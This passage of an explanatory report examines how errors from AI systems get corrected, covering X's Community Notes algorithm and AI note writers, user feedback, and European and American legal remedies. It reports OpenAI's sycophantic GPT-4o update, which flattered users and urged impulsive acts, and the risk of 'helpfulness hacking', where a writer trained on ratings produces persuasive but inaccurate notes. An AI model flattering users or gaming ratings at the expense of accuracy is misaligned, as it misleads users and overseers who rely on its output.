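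DiResta hadn't asked the company for comment because it had answered her last three emails with poop emojis. The closest thing to an official reply came after her article was published, when Grok posted on X that Grokipedia had accepted no edits since April while the model was being reworked. DiResta wondered whether Grok's post was just based on her article, but concluded that it confirmed edits had stopped.

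## Can ratings from people who disagree decide which corrections to show?

On Wikipedia, people argue about a correction until most of them accept it, and on Grokipedia a model decides. Community Notes, the correction system on the social network X, uses a formula. Volunteers write short corrections or explanations, called notes, for posts they think are misleading. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X says it shows a note publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful.

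Nobody at the company marks notes as right or wrong, so the system works without an answer key. It began in 2021 as Birdwatch, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced or tested versions of it.

### How the formula weighs ratings

With a simple majority vote, the political camp with the most raters could approve notes that suited it and block the rest. X therefore uses a bridging algorithm, a scoring rule that favours notes supported by people who usually disagree.

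The algorithm counts a rating of helpful as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. It then tries to explain every rating with one formula:

predicted rating = μ + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

- μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- The rater intercept is how lenient this particular rater is.
- The rater factor stands for the rater's viewpoint, and the note factor for the viewpoint that the note appeals to. If both have the same sign, the predicted rating goes up.
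- The note intercept is the support that remains after the formula has allowed for leniency and viewpoint. X uses it as the note's helpfulness score.

The algorithm estimates raters' factors from the notes they like and dislike, without any questions about their politics. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that these factors closely match political leanings, with left-leaning raters below zero and right-leaning raters above it.

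*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the basic rule in the code that X had published by June 2025. X shows a note if its intercept is above 0.40 and its factor is between −0.5 and 0.5. Other filters also apply.

Suppose that μ is 0.2, that all raters have an intercept of 0, and that each has a factor of either 0.5 or −0.5. Two notes might then compare like this:

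| | Note P | Note Q |
|---|---|---|
| Note intercept | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Note factor | 0.7 | 0 |
| Predicted rating from raters with factor 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Predicted rating from raters with factor −0.5 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Average if 90% of raters have factor 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Does X show it? | No | Yes |

P has the higher average only because most of its raters come from the camp that likes it.

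In practice, the algorithm works backwards from the ratings to the intercept. For P, the two camps' average ratings are 0.80 and 0.10. Their midpoint is 0.45, and subtracting μ leaves the intercept of 0.25. This calculation doesn't depend on the size of each camp, so more supporters from the same camp wouldn't help P.

If only one camp has rated a note, its ratings can't separate helpfulness from partisanship. Suppose a note's raters all have a factor of 0.5 and all call it helpful. Their ratings could be explained equally well by a note intercept of 0.8 with a note factor of 0, or an intercept of 0.3 with a factor of 1. The algorithm chooses between such explanations by penalising large values, and Truong and colleagues report that the penalty on intercepts is five times as heavy as the one on factors. In this example, an intercept of about 0.36 and a factor of about 0.89 give the smallest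 penalty, so X wouldn't show the note even though every rater called it helpful.

The rule also gives each camp something close to a veto. In this example, if everyone in one camp rates a note as helpful, the other camp's average rating must be above 0.5, or the note's factor will be too high.

### AI writers and human raters

Since 2 September 2025, AI systems have been able to write notes too. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain the rules in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company that runs it.

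Raters don't see a new AI writer's first notes. Of its latest 50 notes, at least 95% must have working links and at least 98% must pass an abuse filter. A model must also predict that people would find enough of them helpful. None of these checks tests whether the notes are true.

After that, the number of notes an AI writer may publish depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (notes shown − notes rated not helpful) / all notes

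A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. The average human writer would do badly under this formula. Among human notes with enough ratings to count, X shows 10.4% and raters reject 9.0%, so the hit rate is the difference, 1.4%.

AI-written notes carry a label that raters can see, and only people may rate them. Li, De and colleagues (2025), whose team included academics and X employees, had argued for this division of labour in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. They believed that people trust the notes because of who judges them, so who drafts them matters less.

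AI accounts soon wrote many of the notes the public sees. An early count by the Tow Center, published in Columbia Journalism Review, found that eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of each day's visible notes. Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

Indicator described the people behind the AI accounts as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. But SpaceXAI itself runs the largest AI writer, the Community Writer, through several accounts, so some of the eight may have belonged to the platform. Miller and colleagues say that the Community Writer uses the same public interface as other AI writers and must meet the same quotas.

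### What the platform's own figures show

The Community Writer starts with posts that users have asked about, either by pressing a button to request a note or by asking Grok a question such as "is this true?" One model estimates which posts are likely to end up with a visible note. Two versions of Grok then research the posts and draft notes, and other models reject weak drafts. Once a note is up for rating, software checks its ratings every minute and deletes the note if it seems unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings.

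Miller and colleagues measured the results from 2 to 29 June 2026. The Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, while using only 22% of the raters' work. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. But only 5% to 11% of the posts it wrote about ended up showing one of its notes, depending on how it found the posts.

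The number of notes shown each day was 86% higher in September 2026 than just before AI writers arrived. This compares two dates, so other changes at X could have contributed. Human writers may still have had fewer notes shown than before. If the Community Writer's share was still 52% in September, everyone else's notes came to 0.48 × 1.86 = 0.89 of the old total, a fall of about 11%. Those notes include some by other AI writers, so the fall in human notes would be larger.

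Human contributors may have been losing interest anyway. Truong and colleagues report that 63% of writers who posted their first note in early 2023 were still active six months later, compared with only 44% of those who started in late 2024, well before AI writers joined.

Of the posts on which X showed a note, 42% had notes only from AI writers, and 30% had notes only from people. Miller and colleagues take the 42% as a sign that people saw the AI note, found it good enough and didn't write another. That is plausible for some posts, but human writers may never have noticed others. The percentage doesn't show how often the AI saved somebody work and how often it produced a correction that wouldn't otherwise have existed.

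X has also tried letting people and AI write notes together. Since February 2026, Grok has drafted some notes that contributors can rate and suggest changes to. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 19,146 versions of these notes up to 5 May. The notes generally got better, and suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim helped most. Grok was more likely to adopt factual corrections and added context than opinions about whether the post needed a note. But X showed these notes less often than notes by people or AI alone, largely because too few people rated them.

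### A test by outside researchers

Li and Bakker, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026. Both had helped write the 2025 proposal with X's staff, so they were not complete outsiders, but they used public data and published their code. Their system used Grok to search the web and X, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and to write the note. It rejected about 36% of the posts it examined.

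It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. Politically neutral raters gave human notes an average of about 0.79 and AI notes about 0.10 more. Left-leaning raters also rated AI notes higher by about the same amount, but right-leaning raters rated them only about 0.01 higher.

The difference between AI and human notes looks small when the same person rated both on the same post. The two notes got the same rating in 71.0% of those comparisons, the AI note was rated higher in 15.8%, and the human note was rated higher in 13.2%.

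Yet X showed a smaller share of the AI notes than of the human ones. An analysis of the whole platform from September 2025 to March 2026, R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, found the opposite:

| Share of notes that X showed | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker, one AI writer | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| R Street Institute, all writers | 18.0% | 8.9% |

Timing explains much of Li and Bakker's result. AI writers could work on a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write at once. On posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came first. Human notes collected a median of 51 ratings and AI notes 22. The algorithm's penalty on large values pulls a note's intercept towards zero, and a note needs many ratings to overcome this pull, so late notes tend to score too low.

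To remove this disadvantage, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. A slightly larger share of AI notes than human notes would also have been shown, but that difference could be due to chance.

Another reason R Street's figures probably favour AI notes is that human writers can choose any post, including ones hardly anyone sees, while AI writers receive posts that users have already questioned. In Li and Bakker's sample, the human notes were also on posts that users had questioned, and X showed them about twice as often as human notes in general.

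Raters can also tick reasons for their ratings, and these suggest that they preferred the AI notes mainly for their sources and tone. Raters who liked a note praised its sources more often if an AI had written it (58.2% against 51.2% for human notes). Among raters who found fault with a note, fewer called it argumentative or biased if an AI had written it. But about the same share of these critics ticked "incorrect" for AI notes (24.0%) as for human ones (22.6%).

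The most distinctive complaint from critics of AI notes was that a note wasn't needed. Of these critics, 36.6% ticked that reason, compared with 25.7% for human notes. R Street describes an AI note that correctly identified the origin of a meme character but didn't account for the post being a joke.

### Does "helpful" mean true?

The evidence is encouraging for at least one subject. Miller and colleagues report that Matthew Allen and colleagues, in a 2024 paper in the medical journal *JAMA*, found 97% of the notes they examined about COVID-19 vaccines to be entirely accurate. However, medicine has plenty of authoritative sources, and the study came out before AI writers joined. The 97% figure also doesn't measure how many accurate notes reach the public.

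Agreement between opponents is good evidence against mistakes that come from taking sides, but it offers little protection against mistakes that both sides share. Suppose a post correctly gives 1894 as the founding year of the rowing club, and someone adds a note changing it to 1887, with links to the tourist site and the local paper. Raters on the left and the right check the links and find 1887 on both pages. They have no political reason to disagree, so the false note could get a high intercept. The algorithm works best when raters' errors are independent, but it measures only whether their opinions usually differ.

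Raters may also rely on the same AI model that the writers use. In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% of human notes linked to Grok, compared with 0.4% of the AI notes.

A wrong note can do harm even if raters never approve it. An AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle wrote a mistaken note about a video of a "No Kings" protest, and a screenshot of the note spread before raters had finished judging it, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

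### True notes that never appear

The consensus rule's bigger problem is that it keeps accurate corrections off the site. DiResta (2026) describes an example in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*. After the primary on 2 June 2026, posts on X claimed that Los Angeles had counted 24,000 new votes and that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of them. But the Associated Press's automated feed had updated one group of candidates sixty seconds before the group that included Pratt. Across the two updates he gained 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals.

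DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts with about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes refuted the claim, citing sources such as the county's official results. X showed none of the 60. Most of the accurate notes had plenty of ratings, but the two camps didn't agree about them.

Eight notes said that the false claim was true, and X didn't show those either. So the algorithm kept false notes off the posts, but readers saw no correction. Readers can't tell whether a post has no note because raters found nothing wrong, because raters disagreed about a plain fact, or because nobody looked.

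The joint human and AI note on the original viral post confirmed that results had shown an update without votes for Pratt. This matched what news sites had briefly displayed, but the note was mistaken because it was written without checking whether the count itself had left him out. Later versions were accurate.

A larger sample gave a similar result. On 19 October 2026, the media watchdog NewsGuard looked at 189 posts on X that spread false claims about the American midterm elections. By the next day, only 13 of them (6.9%) carried a note, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). One post, which presented a court-ordered extension of voting hours in Dallas as proof of fraud, had gone seven months without a note and had at least 270,000 views.

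NewsGuard chose posts that matched false claims it was already tracking, so the 6.9% isn't an estimate for all false posts. It also doesn't show how many of the 189 had accurate notes waiting for approval. But the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH, 2024) found that X had never shown 74% of the accurate notes on misinformation about the 2024 American election.

Many other notes don't appear because too few people rate them. Miller and colleagues report that notes generally need at least five ratings before raters can reject them and ten before X will show them. In June 2026, 54% of the undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings. The R Street Institute estimated that X would show 6,193 more AI notes if people rated 7,040 that lacked ratings. That estimate assumes these notes are as good as the rated ones, but they may be worse.

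Quotas for AI writers could widen the gaps on contested subjects. DiResta built an AI writer to correct election rumours and describes the experience in her newsletter, Agents of Influence. People and programs proposed more than a hundred notes on posts falsely claiming that the politician James Talarico had been in a mental institution. When she checked, X had shown about 2% of the notes.

A writer that specialises in such subjects will have a low hit rate. If the rate were 1%, X's formula would allow it five notes a day, a hundredth of what it allows a writer with a 20% rate. DiResta's system has started writing about health as well, because raters like its notes on harmless questions such as what causes body odour. The quota saves raters' time, but it also rewards AI writers for choosing subjects that people already agree on.

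### Late notes and organised voting

Notes that do appear are often late. Truong and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours for notes between January 2021 and January 2025. R Street found a mean delay of 21 to 22 hours in the more recent period, but a median of about six, for both AI and human notes. Most verdicts come within a day, and a few very slow ones raise the mean. R Street counted from when someone wrote the note, so readers may have waited longer. Half of the posts in the Community Writer's largest feed were already more than three hours old when they reached it.

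AI writers can shorten the wait for a first draft, but not the time people need to rate it. According to a public comment to Meta's Oversight Board (2025), X began testing a new way of scoring notes in November 2025 after complaints about delay.

Raters can also try to block a note. Truong and colleagues tested this by running X's published code on invented notes and raters whose real qualities they knew. When every rater judged every note, the algorithm withheld only 1.3% of the notes that deserved to appear. When notes had about as few ratings as they do on X, it withheld 30% to 40%, even though all raters were honest and not politically divided.

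The researchers then added raters who marked good notes as unhelpful. X's filter, which removes people whose ratings often differ from the final outcome, worked while these raters were rare. But once about 12% of raters marked every good note as unhelpful, they shifted the outcomes so much that the filter no longer removed them, and no good notes were shown.

A group that attacked only notes favouring one side had to make up about 20% of raters to suppress all of those notes, and its attack did not affect other notes. Where raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, a group as small as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the notes it targeted.

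These figures come from simulations in which saboteurs could recognise a good note and were a fixed share of all raters. The real system has more defences than the basic algorithm, and 5% of its raters would be tens of thousands of people. But a much smaller group could dominate a note that only a few dozen people have rated.

Some voting on corrections is organised. Columbia Journalism Review describes a case involving Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers that had posted a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy on X. About three hours after someone proposed a corrective note, it had enough support to appear. The channel then asked its followers to rate the note as unhelpful, and after roughly a day the note lost the status it needed to appear. Ordinary raters may have contributed to the change, but the Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals by this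 channel and another.

### Can notes replace fact-checkers?

Meta ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025 and replaced it with notes. In March 2026 its Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, said in an opinion that notes were not an adequate replacement for fact-checking, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*. The story came from the news agency AFP, which has an interest in the outcome because it takes part in Meta's remaining fact-checking programme. Meta went ahead anyway, and in September it began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America.

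The opinion is about Meta, where some arguments against notes are stronger than they are on X. Truong and colleagues say that Meta had published only about 6% of proposed notes and that it doesn't give researchers its data or its algorithm. X publishes both, so outsiders could count the stalled notes in Los Angeles.

Notes also depend on the fact-checkers they are meant to replace. R Street found that AI note writers often cite Reuters, the BBC and fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact. DiResta's system can't open many official election websites because they block automated visitors, so it must wait until a journalist or fact-checker publishes the same information. With fewer fact-checkers, AI note writers would have fewer pages to cite.

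X didn't answer AFP's questions about the NewsGuard sample. Keith Coleman, its vice president of product, told Indicator that "people clearly value notes from AI writers", citing the growing number of visible notes. Miller and colleagues cite research in which reposts of a misleading post fell by 46% after a note appeared on it.

Supporters also argue that a correction is of little use to people who distrust its author. Many Americans distrust professional fact-checkers but may listen to a note that their political allies have approved. AI could help such notes appear on more subjects. R Street found that X showed 15.8% of political notes written by AI but only 5.7% of those written by humans, perhaps because the AI notes were less argumentative.

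DiResta supports Community Notes as an addition to fact-checking, and her evidence fits that position best. Fact-checkers can publish corrections that Community Notes can't show because half the country rejects them. On scams, fake images and miracle cures, where no party has a stake in the falsehood, volunteers and AI writers can cover far more posts than professionals could.

### When writers learn from the ratings that judge them

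SpaceXAI trained one of the Community Writer's two Grok models on data about which notes people found helpful. A second model, trained on similar data, rejects drafts that raters would probably dislike, and a third removes published notes that are doing badly. The system therefore learns at several points what raters approve of.

Li and colleagues had proposed such training in 2025 and called it reinforcement learning from community feedback. In their version, a model predicts how different types of rater would judge a draft and combines the predictions into an expected note intercept. The note-writing model then learns to produce notes with high expected intercepts. This should discourage one-sided notes, which score badly.

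They also named the main danger, "helpfulness hacking", in which a writer learns to produce notes that are polished and persuasive but inaccurate. Wen and colleagues saw something similar when they trained small models on ratings from the public. Bridging makes this harder because a note has to persuade both camps, but an inaccurate note can still do so with a neutral tone and respectable links.

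In an invented example, an AI writer proposes 1,000 notes, of which 900 are accurate and 100 are wrong. Training makes all of its notes more convincing, especially the wrong ones:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate notes that raters approve | 10% of 900 = 90 | 18% of 900 = 162 |
| Wrong notes that raters approve | 3% of 100 = 3 | 12% of 100 = 12 |
| Notes shown | 93 | 174 |
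| Share of shown notes that are wrong | 3% | 7% |

X would show 87% more notes, each rating would achieve more, and the writer would earn a larger quota. These results look like progress, and Miller and colleagues report results of this kind. Their evaluation covers ratings, speed and views, but not the notes' accuracy. The real Community Writer may well have become more accurate through training, since raters do reject many errors, but higher ratings alone can't confirm that.

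An independent check would show whether accuracy is rising along with approval. Because X publishes every note, researchers could draw a random sample of visible notes and look up each claim without seeing the note's ratings or author, as Allen and colleagues did for vaccines. They would need to repeat this every few months for both AI and human notes.

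## What happens when someone reports a false answer, and who must correct it?

Most corrections to AI answers begin with one person who presses a button, fills in a form or writes to the company. Suppose that 10,000 people read a false claim. If 5% of them notice that it is wrong, and 2% of those who notice report it, the developer receives:

10,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 10 reports

Another 490 people noticed the error and did nothing, perhaps because they had already found the right answer and no longer needed the page. These rates are invented, but people in the reading experiments often missed errors even when asked to look for them.

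The number of reports is also a poor guide to which errors matter. With 10,000 readers and the same 2% reporting rate, an obvious mistake that half of them notice brings 100 reports, while a subtle one that only one in 200 notices brings one. A developer who starts with the most-reported errors will therefore start with the ones that fool the fewest people. Readers also report true claims by mistake. If 1% of the 10,000 readers wrongly reject a true claim, and 10% of those are angry enough to complain, that claim gets 10 reports.

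Errors on obscure subjects may never be reported. If 200 people a year read an article with the wrong founding date for a rowing club, then at the same rates there is an 82% chance that nobody reports it that year. Chatbots make this worse because each user gets a slightly different text, so ten reports of one error can look like complaints about ten separate answers. Even when someone does report an error, it may not be corrected. Grokipedia, for example, had thousands of suggestions pending.

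### What a thumbs-down measures

Many chatbots put a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each answer. A click records whether one person liked one answer. People may press thumbs-down because a date is wrong, but also because the answer is too long, is a refusal or contradicts something they believe. A thumbs-up is even weaker evidence of accuracy, since people often ask about things they don't know.

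Suppose a chatbot confidently tells 1,000 people that a club began in 1887, which is false, and tells another 1,000 that the sources disagree about the date. If 5% of the first group spot the error, 15% of the second group find the answer unhelpful, and all of these people click thumbs-down, the false answer gets 50 thumbs-down and the honest one gets 150. Training on those ratings would push the model towards answering "1887".

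OpenAI had trouble with this kind of training in April 2025. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made its model more flattering. OpenAI trains its models to score well on several reward signals, some of which reflect whether an answer is correct or safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that this signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. OpenAI didn't measure how much of the effect came from the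 clicks alone.

The tests before release didn't catch the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and relied on the users' approval. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might reduce flattery, but someone who never learns that a date is wrong can stay satisfied for years. OpenAI still considers thumbs-down clicks useful because they usually mean something went wrong. Reviewers can use them to decide where to look, provided they then check the answer instead of treating the click as proof of an error.

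### What a developer can change

OpenAI could stop the flattery within days because it still had the previous version of the model. It first changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with a user's messages) and then restored the older version, which took about 24 hours. Restoring an older version rarely corrects a single false statement, because that version may well make the same mistake.

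A quick alternative is a filter that blocks certain questions or answers. In December 2024, Ars Technica reported that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write one of several names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had earlier falsely said that he had gone to prison for bribery. The filter blocked that claim, but also every true statement about him or anyone else with the same name. A narrower filter would have to recognise the false claim however it was worded.

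If the error comes from a web page, the developer can exclude the page from the search, or its owner can correct it. Both remedies leave any copies of the error elsewhere in place. If the tourist site were excluded, a chatbot could still find 1887 in the regatta programme and the local paper.

Search can also suppress an error from the model itself. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself, it falsely told him that he had murdered two of his children. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations* says that these answers stopped after an update, and the Austrian privacy group noyb links the change to ChatGPT now searching the web for information about people. But Holmen and noyb fear that the model still contains the falsehood. If it does, the claim could return when a search finds nothing or when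 someone uses the model without search.

Changing the model itself is harder. Its tendency to answer "founded in 1887" depends on a huge set of numbers that it also uses to write about everything else, so an engineer has no single entry to overwrite. The developer can remove documents before the next training run, or train the model on examples with the right answer, but neither guarantees that every related answer will change. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested methods for altering single facts inside a model and found that these often failed to update other facts that followed from the change. A model edited this way might correctly give 1894 as the club's founding year, yet still list the club among those that existed in 1890.

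A current lawsuit alleges that a false AI answer reappeared in different words after it was reported. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes the allegations of James Keene, whose time in prison inspired the television series *Black Bird*. According to Keene, Google's AI Overviews stated in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence, and later that it was for murdering three women. In June 2026, long after he says he told Google of the error, an Overview stated that he was serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina. World Journal's *男遭谷歌AI稱殺害3女 法院准告誹謗* explains that Keene had served 17 months for a marijuana offence and had met a suspected serial killer in prison. The system may have confused the two men.

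### The right to accurate personal data

No general law in Europe or the United States requires anyone to correct a false answer. The closest laws cover information about living people or damage to someone's reputation. The rowing club's date involves neither, so these laws wouldn't help the historian who wants to correct it.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable living people. Article 5(1)(d) requires an organisation to keep such data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, taking into account what it uses the data for. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about themselves corrected. The organisation normally has a month to respond, and anyone dissatisfied can complain to a national data protection authority.

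noyb has tried to apply these rules to ChatGPT. Its first complaint, to the Austrian authority in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024), noyb said that OpenAI had refused to rectify or erase the date on the grounds that correcting the data wasn't possible. The second complaint, which noyb (2025) filed in Norway on 20 March 2025, argued that the false murder story about Holmen breached the accuracy principle. Norway isn't in the EU but applies the GDPR.

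Neither complaint had led to a final decision against OpenAI by March 2026. That follows from Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), which counts only one final enforcement decision on generative AI in Europe, a €15 million fine that the Italian authority imposed on OpenAI for several breaches. A court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026.

In a separate case, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2026) closed a complaint against an AI company after the two sides appeared to have settled it. The company had provided the complainant's data, and had promised to filter their verified details out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account. The complainant had used the right to object to the use of personal data, which differs from the right to rectification, since removing someone's email address from training data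 doesn't correct a false story about them.

Regulators have also disagreed about whether there is anything in a model to correct. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data, so people can exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself. Later that year, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, said whether a model contains personal data depends on the model. If Hamburg is right, a company could meet its duty with a reliable filter, but if a model does contain personal data, a filter may hide the inaccuracy without correcting it.

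### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight applies only to high-risk systems. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

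These duties have not started yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). It moved the start date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including many in hiring, education and law enforcement, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Other high-risk systems have until 2028.

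An ordinary chatbot or AI-written encyclopedia doesn't fall under Article 14, because answering general questions isn't one of the listed high-risk uses. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mostly on its intended purpose. A tool meant to help judges research facts and law is high-risk, for example, even if it runs on the same model as a general chatbot.

Article 50 matters more for public information. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* notes that the article's duty to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot has applied since 2 August 2026. Under paragraph 4, an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it. This disclosure duty doesn't apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

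The exemption therefore has two conditions, but neither specifies how many errors the reviewer must find or how long the review must take. Suppose a website publishes 50 AI-written articles a day, with 30 facts in each. At the 6.5 minutes per fact that Semnani and colleagues' labellers needed, one editor working eight hours could check 74 of the 1,500 facts. If that counted as review, the site could leave out the label even though nobody had checked 95% of the facts. Regulators or courts may demand more. The legal article also creates no duty to correct a false statement after publication.

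### Defamation suits in the United States

American defamation law lets people sue over a false factual statement that someone communicated to a third person and that harms their reputation, but it doesn't give them a general right to a correction. They must also show that the defendant was at fault. Public figures must prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

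The main suits have reached these stages, according to the latest available reports:

| Case | Alleged false statement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | A radio host embezzled money | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Wolf River v. Google, Minnesota | A solar company faced a state lawsuit for deceiving customers | Returned to state court in January 2026 |
| Grybniak v. Google and Grybniak v. X | A court ruling found that a businessman had committed fraud | Suits reported in June 2026 |
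| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware | An activist committed sexual assault and other crimes | Google failed to get the case dismissed in July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google, Illinois | A former prisoner was serving life for murder | Amended complaint filed on 14 October 2026 |

Mark Walters lost his defamation suit against OpenAI for reasons that may not apply to the others. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation of embezzlement against Walters. Riehl knew that ChatGPT could make things up, had seen its warnings, and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. The law professor Eric Goldman sets out the court's three grounds in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he admitted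 that he had suffered no damage. He also couldn't get punitive damages because he had never asked for a retraction.

Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, thinks the first ground may get weaker as people come to trust AI answers more. She also says that anyone who sues will find it hard to prove how many people saw a false statement, because a chatbot's answers vary, whereas a newspaper prints the same words for all its readers.

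Wolf River Electric has better evidence of damage. *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reports the company's account that AI Overviews cited pages that didn't contain the claim about a state lawsuit, and that one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract because of the claim. *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025), in The Star, reports that the company's executives had first tried Google's own error-correction tools, without success.

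Sergii Grybniak's suits concern AI answers that exaggerated a real case against him. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) explains that the American financial regulator accused him of fraud, but the court found only that he had sold unregistered securities. He settled the remaining allegations without admitting or denying them. Anyone who compared the AI answers with the ruling could have found the mistake. Grybniak says the answers continued after he told both companies about them.

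### When a report becomes evidence

Reporting an error can help someone in court even if the developer ignores the report. A developer can't know about each false answer in advance, but it will find it harder to claim ignorance once it has received a specific complaint.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says he first complained to Google in public posts on X in December 2023. A Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024, she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. He also sent letters that reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. His suit lists 22 false statements from the following weeks. One of them, that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol, appears four times between 15 and 27 August.

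In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) ruled that these warnings might help prove actual malice. She wrote that it was possible that the letters identified the statements in the suit, that they reached the people responsible for Google's AI, and that those people could have acted but didn't. At this stage, Delaware law requires only that the plaintiff's account be possible. The judge hadn't seen the letters and made no finding that the account is true.

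The low threshold also let Starbuck cite Google's AI as evidence of how far the falsehoods had spread. The AI had allegedly generated a response saying it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a system that, by his own account, kept getting facts wrong. The judge left the question of its reliability for a later stage, when the parties will have to produce evidence. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) also reports that Starbuck had earlier dropped a similar case against Meta.

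### Can a warning shift the duty to the reader?

Google has argued that its disclaimers protect it. Mealey's *Google* (2026), a legal news report, describes a brief in which the company told an Illinois court that ordinary users wouldn't take AI Overviews as statements of fact. If courts accept that, readers will have to find the errors themselves. Goldman points out that such a rule would end this type of lawsuit.

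A court in Munich rejected a similar argument in June 2026. Google's AI Overviews had linked two publishing companies to scams by confusing them with other firms. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. According to ABP Live's *German Court Holds Google Responsible For Fake AI Responses*, the judges replied that the overviews were self-contained statements and gave readers no sign that they were unreliable. Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability* reports that the court also said a summary would be pointless if users had to check everything in it.

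Search engines have some legal protection because they point to other people's pages. The Munich court held that this protection doesn't cover AI Overviews, because Google writes them itself, and ordered Google to stop spreading the false claims. Engadget's *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* reports that the publishers had first sent Google a formal demand, but say it didn't respond properly. The ruling isn't final, and Google said it would appeal.

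The order puts the duty on Google, which can change the system, but it doesn't make the technical problem easier. Google has to prevent the same accusation from reappearing in different words, which may take more than blocking a sentence.

### Does human oversight make a flawed system look safe?

The AI Act's oversight rules and its labelling exemption both count on people to find errors. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee software used in government decisions. His argument goes like this:

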